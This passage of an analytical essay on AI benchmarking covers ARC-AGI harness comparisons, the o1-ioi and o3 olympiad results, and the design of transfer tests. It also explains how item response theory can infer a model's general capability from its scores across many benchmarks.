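On ARC-AGI-2, a model with a specialized harness and a general model used by itself earned nearly equal scores a year before Fields Model and Argon did. Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's code-repairing harness. The model scored 31% by itself at $0.81 a task and 54% in the harness at $31 a task. In the same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 54% without an outside harness.

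Poetiq gained 23 points at 38 times the cost, and some of those points might have come from making more attempts. To find out, an evaluator would have to spend the same amount on a plain strategy, such as sampling many answers and submitting the two most common. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses a similar control in its ARC-AGI-3 experiments. One version of VISTA could try repeatedly but could not update its memory, while others could revise the memory or the entire harness. The revisions clearly helped, so the gain in that case did not come only from more attempts.

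The two 54% scores support different predictions. Customers could use GPT-5.2 Pro, the same system that earned the score, for other work. Poetiq's harness would need changes first, since Chollet and colleagues describe the refinement harnesses they had observed as domain-specific. Poetiq did report that its harness produced similar gains with a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a task.

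People outside OpenAI also can't tell exactly which parts of GPT-5.2 Pro are the model and which are software around it. The ARC-AGI-3 report acknowledges that a commercial model may use its own tools behind its interface. An apparent comparison between a harness and no harness could therefore be between a visible harness and a hidden one. The hidden harness would at least still be there when a customer gave the model a different task.

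### Hand-made strategy against general training

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the cleanest comparison available. OpenAI entered a specialized version of a general model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, then tried a later general model on the same problems. Entrants in this contest write programs to solve six difficult problems, each divided into subtasks, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

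The specialized system, o1-ioi, began as the general model o1. OpenAI gave it further reinforcement learning on programming, then added a strategy designed for the olympiad:

1. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It wrote random test inputs, along with other programs to check that the inputs were valid.
3. It grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all the test inputs.
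4. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.
5. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks and moving on once it had solved one.

The later model, o3, received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 programs for it. OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. People still chose this selection rule, but it requires no knowledge of how the olympiad works.

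| System | How it chose its submissions | Submissions per problem | Points out of 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection needed | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation | 50 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The designed strategy for selecting programs to submit added 57 points to o1-ioi's score, and a perfect strategy would have added about 206. o1-ioi often wrote a good program but failed to select it, and ensembles face the same gap between coverage and score. With the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored more than 180 points higher than o1-ioi did with its designed strategy.

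OpenAI also measured the effect of each part of o1-ioi on Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates its competitors. The general o1 had a rating of 1673. Further training raised it to 1807, a very simple filter that rejected programs failing the published examples raised it to 2092, and the rest of the strategy raised it to 2214. The filter produced more than half of the total gain. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without the designed strategy.

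OpenAI noticed that o3 had learned to carry out part of the strategy itself. When an answer was hard to check, it sometimes wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' outputs, a step nobody had designed for it.

The comparison is limited because o3 had far more training than o1 and OpenAI tested it after the olympiad, though a search found none of the problems in its training data. A stronger general model beat a weaker one with expert help, but such help might still have helped o3.

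### Do specialized results forecast general ones?

o3's success suggests a way to read specialized scores. If people can get a high score by building a harness around today's model, perhaps tomorrow's model will get it without one. ARC-AGI-3's technical report expects the best and most general ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models. Its example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Researchers first got this from models through prompts, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it. The Decoder likewise connects the software that people built around models for earlier ARC puzzles with the coding products Claude Code and Codex.

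The delays in these cases vary a lot.

| Specialized result | General result | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | o1, 2024 | Over two years |
| o1-ioi at the olympiad, 2024 | o3 on the same problems, reported in February 2025 | About five months |
| Schema on public ARC-AGI-3 games, July 2026 | Astra with the adapter on semi-private games, September 2026 | About two months |
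| Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2, December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Less than a month |

The shortest delays are too short for one system to have been based on the other. Companies take months to train and release a large model, so OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.2 Pro in response to Poetiq. A better explanation is that a harness helps current models do what they can almost do alone, and the next models are just good enough to do it without one. For example, ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. Schema had already imposed something similar on weaker models from outside. It makes little difference to a forecaster whether OpenAI copied the idea or the model learned it in training.

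In 2025, Tufa Labs won a preview contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 12.58%, using StochasticGoose, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. The two leading entries both tried as many actions as they could, hoping to win by chance. When the full benchmark came out seven months later, the leading general models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. They passed 12.58% only in the summer or autumn of 2026, about a year after the preview, and they did so through a different ability, working out the rules of the games. The preview used different games and scoring conditions, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, StochasticGoose's result gave little reason to expect that general models would soon succeed.

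StochasticGoose, like Deep Blue, contained no general model, while the systems in the table did. A general model that scores highly with a harness must be able to do most of the individual steps, but a high score from a specialist without such a model may show only that the task has a shortcut.

A harness can still help other models after one model no longer needs it. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy much like o1-ioi's, used eight months after OpenAI reported o3's result. The strategy was to generate many programs, group them by behaviour, rank the groups and submit from each group in turn. With it, gpt-oss-120b became the first open-weight model to win gold, at the 2025 olympiad. Chollet and colleagues expect general harness improvements to keep moving into commercial systems, and specialized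 knowledge and checking to keep giving the highest accuracy on particular tasks.

There is also a selection effect, because people remember the cases where general models caught up, and nobody keeps a list of the harness tricks that no developer built into a model.

Argon, a general model, reached 91% about two months before the specialized Fields Model did. Fields Model's score therefore can't be used to predict that general models will reach 91%, though it may be better evidence about cost.

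### Which score to report

The harness can change which model seems to be ahead. Faisal reports that on ARC-AGI-3 in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With provider adapters, Astra scored 100% and Argon 97.5%. Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable, so the adapter results can't show which of the three is best. Argon's improvement does show that its 49.8% reflects its memory settings as much as its ability to play.

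ARC Prize originally held that everyone should get the same simple setup. The technical report compares a model to a person who walks into the testing centre without having heard of the games. People can solve the games without a briefing or tools, so a generally intelligent system should need no special help either. If each company supplied its own harness, its score would partly measure how hard its engineers had worked on ARC-AGI-3.

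OpenAI replies that a common setup isn't neutral. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning between steps, and ChatGPT and Codex run them that way. A test that discards this reasoning measures the models under conditions few users of those products will encounter. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings their developers use in real products.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but it is right that the standard harness favors models that put useful notes in their visible replies over those that leave them in their private reasoning. However, companies' settings differ, so comparing models that each run through their own company's adapter also compares the adapters. A company could even hide help for a particular benchmark behind its interface.

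A workable rule would be to allow any setting that ordinary customers can use and that stays the same for every task. Retained reasoning and compaction meet this rule, as far as an outsider can tell, but Schema doesn't. ARC Prize has moved some way towards this rule by including results from both the standard harness and the adapters on its leaderboard. Buyers will usually care more about the adapter score, as will safety evaluators who need to know the most a model can do. Someone studying how much a model depends on its software needs both scores.

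A Kaggle entry gets only one score because the entrant builds the whole system and the contest tests it as a unit. If Fields Model contains a general model, the most informative ablation would be to run that model on the same puzzles without Chen's software, then run the software with a different model. Other researchers could try both on the public puzzles.

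## Transfer tests

A transfer test shows what a system can do on other tasks. The evaluator leaves the system intact, gives it tasks that differ in a controlled way from those it was built or trained for, and measures how much of its original score it keeps. An ablation instead shows which part of the system produced the score.

### What can change

In one puzzle, the solver fills the biggest outline with the colour of a lone cell. An evaluator could change this puzzle in at least five ways, and each would expose a different weakness.

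| What changes | Example | A system that would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface details | New colours, a rotated grid | One that has stored the answers |
| The rule, within a known concept | Fill the smallest outline, or line the outlines up by size | One with a ready-made operation for "biggest" and nothing else about size |
| The concept | Let each object fall until it hits something | A program search with no operation for falling |
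| The format | The same rule in a photograph or a game | One that can only turn a grid of digits into another grid |
| The domain | Find the program using the most memory on a server and stop it | Any system built only for puzzles |

Passing a transfer test means less if the developer anticipated the change it introduces. NVARC trains on rotated and recoloured copies of every puzzle, so new colours would hardly affect its score. New questions written to match old ones, such as those in GSM1k, also change little beyond surface details.

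The order of difficulty of the five changes varies between systems. NVARC's developers cut its vocabulary to 16 symbols, so it couldn't answer in English even if it had inferred the rule. It might handle a new concept in a grid but fail on a familiar one in a sentence. A failure after a change of format is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks the concept.

New benchmarks also tend to change several things at once. If a grid solver fails at a game that has an unfamiliar concept, no instructions and hundreds of moves, nobody can tell which of these caused the failure. Evaluators learn more by changing one thing at a time, although tasks in real work usually differ in several ways at once.

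### Different or just harder?

The main problem with any transfer test is that the new tasks may be harder. A student who gets 90% in first-year physics and 60% in second-year physics hasn't necessarily failed to transfer what they learned.

The usual remedy is to give both the old and new tests to people and other systems, and compare how much their scores drop. Suppose two systems score 90% on an old test with 120 tasks and then take a new one of the same length.

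| | Old test | New test | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| System B | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| People | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

Each system's drop is the difference between its scores on two separate sets, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. A's true drop could be from about 1 to 19 points, and B's from about 61 to 79.

People did equally well on both tests, so the new tasks are probably not much harder in general. A scored 80% on them, so a machine can do most of them. B therefore probably relied on something in the old test that is missing from the new one, and A mostly didn't. This could be a stock of similar practice puzzles, or something more mundane, such as a grid size that B's software assumes.

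If people's scores had dropped from 95% to 30%, B's drop would be only five points bigger than theirs, which would be little evidence that B is narrow. A's score would have fallen far less than people's did.

People are an imperfect measure of a test's difficulty, because what is easy for them may be hard for a machine. A person takes in a 30-by-30 grid at a glance, but a language model may have to read 900 digits. That's one reason to test other systems too. They are also an imperfect measure, because if they all practised for the old test, they may all score lower on the new one and make it look harder than it is.

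Starting scores near the top also make transfer results harder to interpret. Two systems that both score 90% may differ in how hard a problem they can solve, and a harder test would reveal that difference even if both were equally general. An evaluator can reduce this effect by comparing the new tasks only with old tasks that took people about as long to solve.

### One concept, ten puzzles

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell describe a benchmark that uses different rules to test the same concept. They chose 16 concepts that appear in ARC, such as counting, copying, and inside versus outside, and wrote ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle. They kept the puzzles fairly easy so that a failure would suggest a missing concept rather than an inability to follow a long chain of steps.

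People solved about 91% of the test grids in ConceptARC. Johan Sokrates Wind's search program, which won the 2020 Kaggle contest, solved about half. GPT-4 solved about a fifth, and about a third in a later study by Mitchell and colleagues that gave it a fuller prompt. These scores are now out of date for general models, but someone who had used ConceptARC in 2023 to decide which system was more general would have picked Wind's program, which could only fill in grids.

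Wind's program had solved only about 20% of the hidden tasks in the original contest, and its score more than doubled on ConceptARC. The ConceptARC puzzles were easier, so the increase is not good evidence of transfer. A transfer test can hide a program's narrowness if it is easier than the original test, or exaggerate it if it is harder.

The scores for separate concepts are more informative than the total. Wind's program solved about three quarters of the grids about extending something to a boundary, but less than a quarter of those about copying. People scored above 80% on every concept. Each concept had 30 grids, so the standard error of each of the program's two scores is about eight points, or somewhat more because the three grids in a puzzle share a rule. A gap of around 50 points is far too large to be due to chance. The program could express some concepts in many forms and others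 in only a few, as one would expect from a hand-coded list of operations.

However, a correct grid doesn't show that the solver had the intended concept. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave ConceptARC puzzles to reasoning models, including o3, and asked for the rule in words as well as the output grid. They classed each rule as wrong, correct in the intended way, or correct for the grids shown but based on something the puzzle's makers hadn't intended.

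When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did. When the models received images instead, their accuracy fell sharply, though they often still found the right rule and then failed to produce the exact grid. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images.

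The puzzle with the outlines shows how an unintended rule could go unnoticed. On most grids, "fill the outline made of the most cells" gives the same answer as "fill the outline with the largest area inside it." The answers differ when one outline is long and thin. A solver using the first rule would pass the original puzzle but fail a variation with such an outline, so an evaluator who asks for the solver's rule can learn which variation to write next.

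Asking a solver to state its rule is not enough by itself, because a model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer, and people who apply a rule correctly sometimes describe it badly. Varying the task avoids this problem because it tests what the solver does.

### The fall from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 offered a natural transfer test when it came out in 2025. Its puzzles were harder than those in ARC-AGI-1 but had the same format, so developers could run existing solvers on them without a redesign. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), reports very low scores for the systems of the time, whether or not they were engineered for ARC.

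| System | Kind | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of score kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 Kaggle winner | Specialized | 53.5% | About 3% | About 6% |
| o3, medium effort | General | 53% | About 3% | About 6% |
| Wind's program | Specialized | About 20% | Under 2% | Under 10% |
| TRM | Specialized | 45% | 8% | 18% |
| CompressARC | Specialized | 20% | 4% | 20% |

o3 and the Kaggle winner had similar scores on the original benchmark and again on the transfer test. Two tiny specialized networks kept a larger share of their scores than o3 did. These results fit poorly with the view that general models transfer and specialized ones don't.

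TRM's 8% on ARC-AGI-2 is weaker evidence of transfer than the same score from a system finished before the benchmark came out. TRM's developer published it months after the benchmark's release and could prepare for the new puzzles.

CompressARC is more useful as a control. This network of only 76,000 parameters starts each puzzle with random values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It therefore can't have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 through its training data, although its designers may have shaped the network with those puzzles in mind. It still lost four fifths of its score. The new puzzles are much harder, at least for a method like this one, and some of the fall in the other rows presumably has the same cause.

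ARC-AGI-2 tasks don't seem to be much harder for people than ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) found that people solved an average of 64% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize reported an average of about 60% for its testers on ARC-AGI-2. The groups and conditions differed, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people could solve, which would tend to raise the ARC-AGI-2 average. Even so, a fair comparison would be very unlikely to show people's scores falling by nine tenths.

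Both kinds of system lacked something that people have, but they weren't necessarily equally general. A score of 3% is three or four puzzles out of 120, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. If o3 had been twice as good as the Kaggle winner at the new puzzles, the test could easily have failed to detect the difference.

The change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 mostly made one kind of task harder. In the terms of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, it tested capability within ARC more than generality. o3 could also solve olympiad programming problems at gold-medal level, while the Kaggle winner could not have solved any problems in that domain. A model can handle many domains and still fail at the harder tasks in one of them.

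Both groups have since recovered, with Fields Model scoring 91.25% and the general model GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 95.8%. But their developers could by then study the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and had trained new models and built new solvers. The recovery shows how quickly people can prepare systems for a known kind of task, and is only weak evidence of how the systems of early 2025 would have transferred.

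### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-3 differs from its predecessor far more than ARC-AGI-2 did, because it replaces the grid puzzles with games. ARC Prize tested many general models on both benchmarks in 2026, and some that scored about the same on ARC-AGI-2 scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-2, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. The difference is two or three puzzles, well within sampling error. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%.

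ARC Prize reports ARC-AGI-3 results from both the standard harness and provider adapters, and the results table doesn't identify which one produced each score. Without that information, it would be a mistake to interpret these results like those of systems B and A in the worked example, even though they look almost exactly the same.

For some models, other reports indicate whether the table's score came from an adapter or the standard harness. The table gives Gemini 4 Argon 97.46% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%, and Faisal gives the same figures, rounded, for their runs with adapters. Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72% in the table but 81.2% with the standard harness, so the higher figure is almost certainly from an adapter too. Scores from before September, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78%, come from the standard harness. The table therefore includes both kinds of score, and seems to show each model's best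 result.

Sonnet may have had an adapter while Inkling had only the standard harness. In Lencevicius's experiment on four public games, switching harnesses moved a single model from 9.2 to 71.8, so a gap of 70 points could in principle come mostly from differences in memory. Losing its history might lower Inkling's score more than it would most models', since Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the company trained the model with several ways of condensing a long history.

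Sonnet is probably the better player anyway. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), it was the first Sonnet model to finish *Pokémon Red* using only screenshots, which also requires long exploration. But the size of the difference will remain unclear until ARC Prize or someone else publishes both models' scores with the same harness.

Both companies built their models for many kinds of work, so this isn't a comparison between a specialist and a generalist. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) shows that neither model is consistently ahead on coding benchmarks. On FrontierCode 2.0, Inkling scored 25% and Sonnet at medium effort scored 11%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Inkling scored 13% and Sonnet scored 30%. Anthropic reports 70.6% for Sonnet on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the effort setting or the test setup can matter more than the choice of model.

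Paired scores can also mislead when the two tests were run at different effort levels. ARC Prize's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the first score is for maximum effort and the second for high effort, because there was no time to run the ARC-AGI-3 games at maximum. The comparable ARC-AGI-2 score, at high effort, is 88.3%.

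Five models' ARC-AGI-3 scores allow a cleaner comparison because they come from the standard harness. For each score, either Faisal says so or ARC Prize published it before introducing the adapters.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% |
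| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 88.3% | 30.2% |

The scores in the first column are within eight points of one another, while those in the second span more than 70 points. Sol scores slightly higher than Argon on the puzzles but far lower on the games. Among general models, then, nearly equal ARC-AGI-2 scores poorly predict ARC-AGI-3 scores under the same conditions.

Some of this spread reflects how well each model writes notes to itself. With adapters, Astra, Fable and Argon score within three points of one another. But Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games with OpenAI's memory settings, so note-writing can't explain all of the spread.

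How well a test can compare models also depends on when they take it. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize. Those scores were so low that they barely distinguished the models. By November, the best models with adapters had reached the ceiling, so their scores no longer showed which was better. The benchmark was therefore useful for comparing leading models' transfer for roughly half a year.

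#### What people score on the games

The comparison with humans depends on how human performance is measured. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of the games, and that it tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% under the benchmark's formula. These claims can both be true because someone solved each game, but the typical person did not solve them all efficiently. The formula squares the ratio of the reference number of moves to the player's, so a player who finishes every level with 1.4 times the reference number scores about 51%.

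Sonnet's 72% is good and Inkling's 2.55% is very poor compared with the average tester, but both fall short of the best person on each game. An evaluator who compares a system's drop with people's has to use the same kind of human score on both tests. Comparing "every puzzle was solved by at least one person" on one test with "the average person got 48%" on the other would show a large human drop even if people did equally well on both.

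Subtracting an ARC-AGI-3 score from an ARC-AGI-2 score is also dubious, since ARC-AGI-2 measures the share of puzzles solved and ARC-AGI-3 rewards efficient play. It is safer to compare each system with people on each test. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra at maximum effort with the adapter used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, so it at least matched people in efficiency. ARC Prize still declined to call it generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

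#### A smaller step that also matters

A transfer test can also use a smaller change than going from grids to games. Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, a big jump over earlier models, but The Decoder reports that it made no comparable jump on Witness, a private benchmark of similar interactive puzzles. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes.

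If that is right, some of Opus 5's gain was specific to one family of games, even though Opus 5 is a general model by any ordinary definition. Alternatively, Witness might require something that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't, and people's results on both would help decide between these explanations. Either way, a second set of games by different authors is an easy check, and it comes closer to isolating one change than a new format does.

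#### What the pairs leave out

These comparisons include no specialized grid solver. The 2026 Kaggle results don't show whether such a solver's skill transfers either, because competitors could enter a different system in each contest. Someone would have to run Fields Model's grid solver unchanged on a new task to learn whether its skill transfers.

### A protocol for an evaluator

Such a test isn't hard to describe. An evaluator who wanted to compare Fields Model with Argon could proceed as follows.

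1. *Freeze both systems.* The developer hands over the weights, code, prompts and harness, or names a dated version of a commercial model.
2. *Bar further work by the developers.* The systems may learn from examples supplied with the new tasks, but people may not adjust them.
3. *Fix the budget.* Each system gets the same money or computing time per task.
4. *Choose the tasks after submission.* The evaluator draws them at random from a large pool that the developers haven't seen.
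5. *Run people and reference systems on the same tasks.*
6. *Report each drop with its error.*

Fields Model is easy to freeze because Chen's code is public and runs offline. Argon is harder to freeze because it runs on Google's computers, so an outsider has to trust that the model behind a version name stays the same and that Google doesn't add help for the new tasks once it sees them.

The ban on developer work should still allow systems to adapt themselves during a test. NVARC trains a small add-on for every puzzle, for example, and a general model might write its own tools for a game. But if Chen spends a weekend writing new operations, the result is evidence of Chen's ability to adapt the system, so the ban should cover that work. A separate test could let developers work for a fixed number of days after the frozen test, with the second score reported next to the first. This would help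 show how much work it takes to adapt a system, as long as readers didn't confuse the two scores.

A common budget treats systems equally but can put a general model at a disadvantage. Argon may need several dollars to do what Fields Model does for much less, and a cap of 42 cents a task, like the old Kaggle limit, could make a general model fail at tasks it can do. A cap that is too high removes the incentive to be efficient. Testing at two budgets would show whether a system's score drops because it reaches the spending limit or because it can't solve the tasks. The evaluator should also record timeouts separately from wrong answers.

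Choosing tasks after submission protects against developers who prepare for a known test, but the evaluator could still pick tasks that suit one side. To guard against this, the evaluator can lock the pool of tasks before receiving the systems, then draw tasks from it at random. The pool should contain tasks at several distances from the original, including new rules for old concepts, new concepts in grids, and familiar concepts in other formats. The results would then show where each system's score collapses as tasks get further from the original, instead of only a single drop.

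A transfer test needs many new tasks to measure a drop in score precisely. If a system scored 90% on 120 old tasks and scores near 50% on the new ones, the evaluator needs about 135 new tasks to estimate the drop to within ten points either way, with 95% confidence. With only 25 games, and scores that typically differ from the mean by 40 points, the margin on the new score alone is about 16 points. Levels of the same game share their rules, so counting each level as a separate task would make the result look more certain than it is. When two systems take the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task, because an unusually hard set of tasks affects both.

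Recruiting human testers can cost less than running a model. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game completed, or about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. At that rate, ten attempts at each of 25 games would cost roughly $3,200 plus bonuses. Astra's runs on the semi-private games cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each.

### Zero or left out?

The hardest decision for an evaluator is whether to record a zero or leave a system out when it can't accept the new tasks at all. For example, the contest only required Fields Model to take grids and return grids, so it may not be able to accept a game or a paragraph of English.

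One argument for giving a system zero on a test it can't take is that someone who needs the task done gets nothing from that system. Leaving the test out would also reward narrow systems. Suppose a grid solver scores 91% on one of five tests and can't run the other four, while a general model averages 60% over all five. The grid solver's average is 91% if the evaluator ignores the tests it can't run, but 18% if they count as zero. Ignoring them could even rank a chess engine that accepts only chess positions as the most general system. ARC Prize already marks missing outputs as incorrect, although its rule covers models that attempted a test and didn't finish.

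One objection to giving a system zero on tasks it can't attempt is that the score may reflect an incompatible format rather than a lack of ability. Every system has formats it can't accept. A text-only model can't process a photograph, and even Astra can't play a game without software to submit its moves. A sensible examiner would give a blind candidate a reasoning test in braille instead of scoring them zero on the printed version. Similarly, if twenty lines of code would let a system attempt the new tasks, a zero reflects the choice of format more than what the system can do.

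An adapter can handle many of these cases. It should only translate, for example by turning a picture of a grid into digits, and give no advice about how to solve the tasks. The evaluator, not the developer, should write it and offer the same one to every system.

Translating a game into puzzle format would not be enough for Fields Model to play it. An adapter could convert each frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game into a grid, and give Fields Model pairs of frames from before and after a move as if they were a puzzle's demonstrations. Fields Model might then predict the next frame quite well, but something else would still have to decide which moves to try, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. An adapter that did all this would be playing the game itself, with Fields Model as one of its tools.

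The frozen system cannot play the game in that case, so zero is the right score on a test of whether it can. Fields Model could earn a meaningful score on a separate test of predicting frames, which would show how much of its skill with rules carries over beyond ordinary puzzles. The evaluator should report both scores and mark the zero as "could not run", to distinguish it from the failure of a system that explored the game for 500 moves and learned nothing.

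Evaluators should include the zeros in an average over all the tests if they want to compare what the systems can do as they stand. If they want to study a particular concept, they should leave out systems that had no way to show whether they had it.

The launch of ARC-AGI-4 would be a good occasion to try all this. Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas instead of applying known ones. An evaluator could freeze Fields Model and a dated version of Argon before then, and would be wise to publish the rule about zeros at the same time, before anyone knows which system it will disadvantage.

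## Inferring generality from scores on many benchmarks

A transfer test requires new tasks, human testers and access to the systems. An evaluator without these can use the scores that companies and outside testers publish for most general models on many benchmarks. If a model does about as well on other benchmarks as its puzzle score would suggest, its success on the puzzles probably came from general ability. If it does far worse, something specific to the puzzles probably helped.

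### One score and two unknowns

Suppose a system's score on a benchmark depends on its general ability *g*, its specific advantage *s* on that benchmark, and the benchmark's difficulty *d*:

*score* = σ(*g* + *s* − *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. It gives 50% when *x* is 0, 91% when *x* is 2.3, and 9% when *x* is −2.3. The specific advantage includes anything that helps on this benchmark but not on others, such as practice puzzles, hand-written operations or a harness designed for the format.

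If the puzzles have a difficulty of 0, a score of 91% means *g* + *s* = 2.3. The system could have a general ability of 2.3 and no specific advantage, or a general ability of −1.7 and a specific advantage of 4. Infinitely many other pairs fit equally well, and testing the system on more puzzles wouldn't show which pair is correct.

Now suppose two systems with those values take four more benchmarks, on which neither has a specific advantage.

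| Benchmark | Difficulty | General system | Specialized system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | 0 | 91% | 91% |
| School science | −1 | 96% | 33% |
| Programming | 0 | 91% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 1 | 79% | 6% |
| Operating a computer | 2 | 57% | 2% |

An evaluator who knows the benchmarks' difficulties can estimate a system's general ability from its scores. The specialized system's four new scores all fit a general ability of −1.7, which predicts a puzzle score of 15%. Its actual score is 76 percentage points higher. This difference is the *residual*, and on the scale inside the formula it equals the specific advantage of 4. The general system's residual is zero.

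The evaluator should leave the puzzle score out when estimating general ability. Averaging over all five benchmarks would give the specialized system an ability of −0.9 and a predicted puzzle score of 29%. The residual would shrink to 62 points, because part of the system's specific advantage on puzzles would count as general ability.

Even five scores can't determine general ability without an assumption, because they depend on six unknowns: the general ability and a specific advantage on each benchmark. Adding 1 to the ability and subtracting 1 from every advantage changes none of the scores. The example avoids this problem with the assumption that the advantages on the other four benchmarks are zero. But an ensemble of five specialists, one for each benchmark, could have the same scores as the general system.

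Something other than specialization can also cause a residual. An evaluator who had only Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with the provider adapter might mistake the harness's contribution for skill at games.

### A common scale for benchmarks

In practice, nobody knows the difficulties in advance either. The usual solution is *item response theory*, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as mathematical models that relate a hidden trait, such as knowledge, to people's responses. If enough students take two exams, their results show which exam is harder, and an examiner can then compare students who took only one.

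Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to AI models. Their equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

*score* = σ(α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets the model solve many more of them. The formula has no term for a specific advantage, so any such advantage shows up as a residual or distorts the other estimates.

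The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by the same amount, or if every slope doubled while every capability and difficulty halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. They then fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

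The fit was good for benchmarks with many scores. R², which equals 1 when predictions are perfect, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of the errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

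The research organization Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. The index's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and GPT-5 mini at medium effort scores about 142. Epoch AI reports that this model scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. The index accounts for this difference in difficulty, so the 59-point gap need not mean that the model has a special talent for contests.

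In 2026, Epoch AI added indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each index keeps the benchmarks' estimated difficulties and slopes but re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in that domain alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. The five-point difference is the residual from the example, calculated for a whole domain.

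The cybersecurity index needed 34 extra benchmarks because the general index included almost none on cybersecurity. A high score on the general index is therefore only indirect evidence that a model is good at hacking. It suggests that the model can do things that tend to go with hacking ability.

Fields Model can't have an index like this because Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks, and Fields Model has only a score on ARC-AGI-2. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own domain.

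### One large factor and one small one

A single index is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

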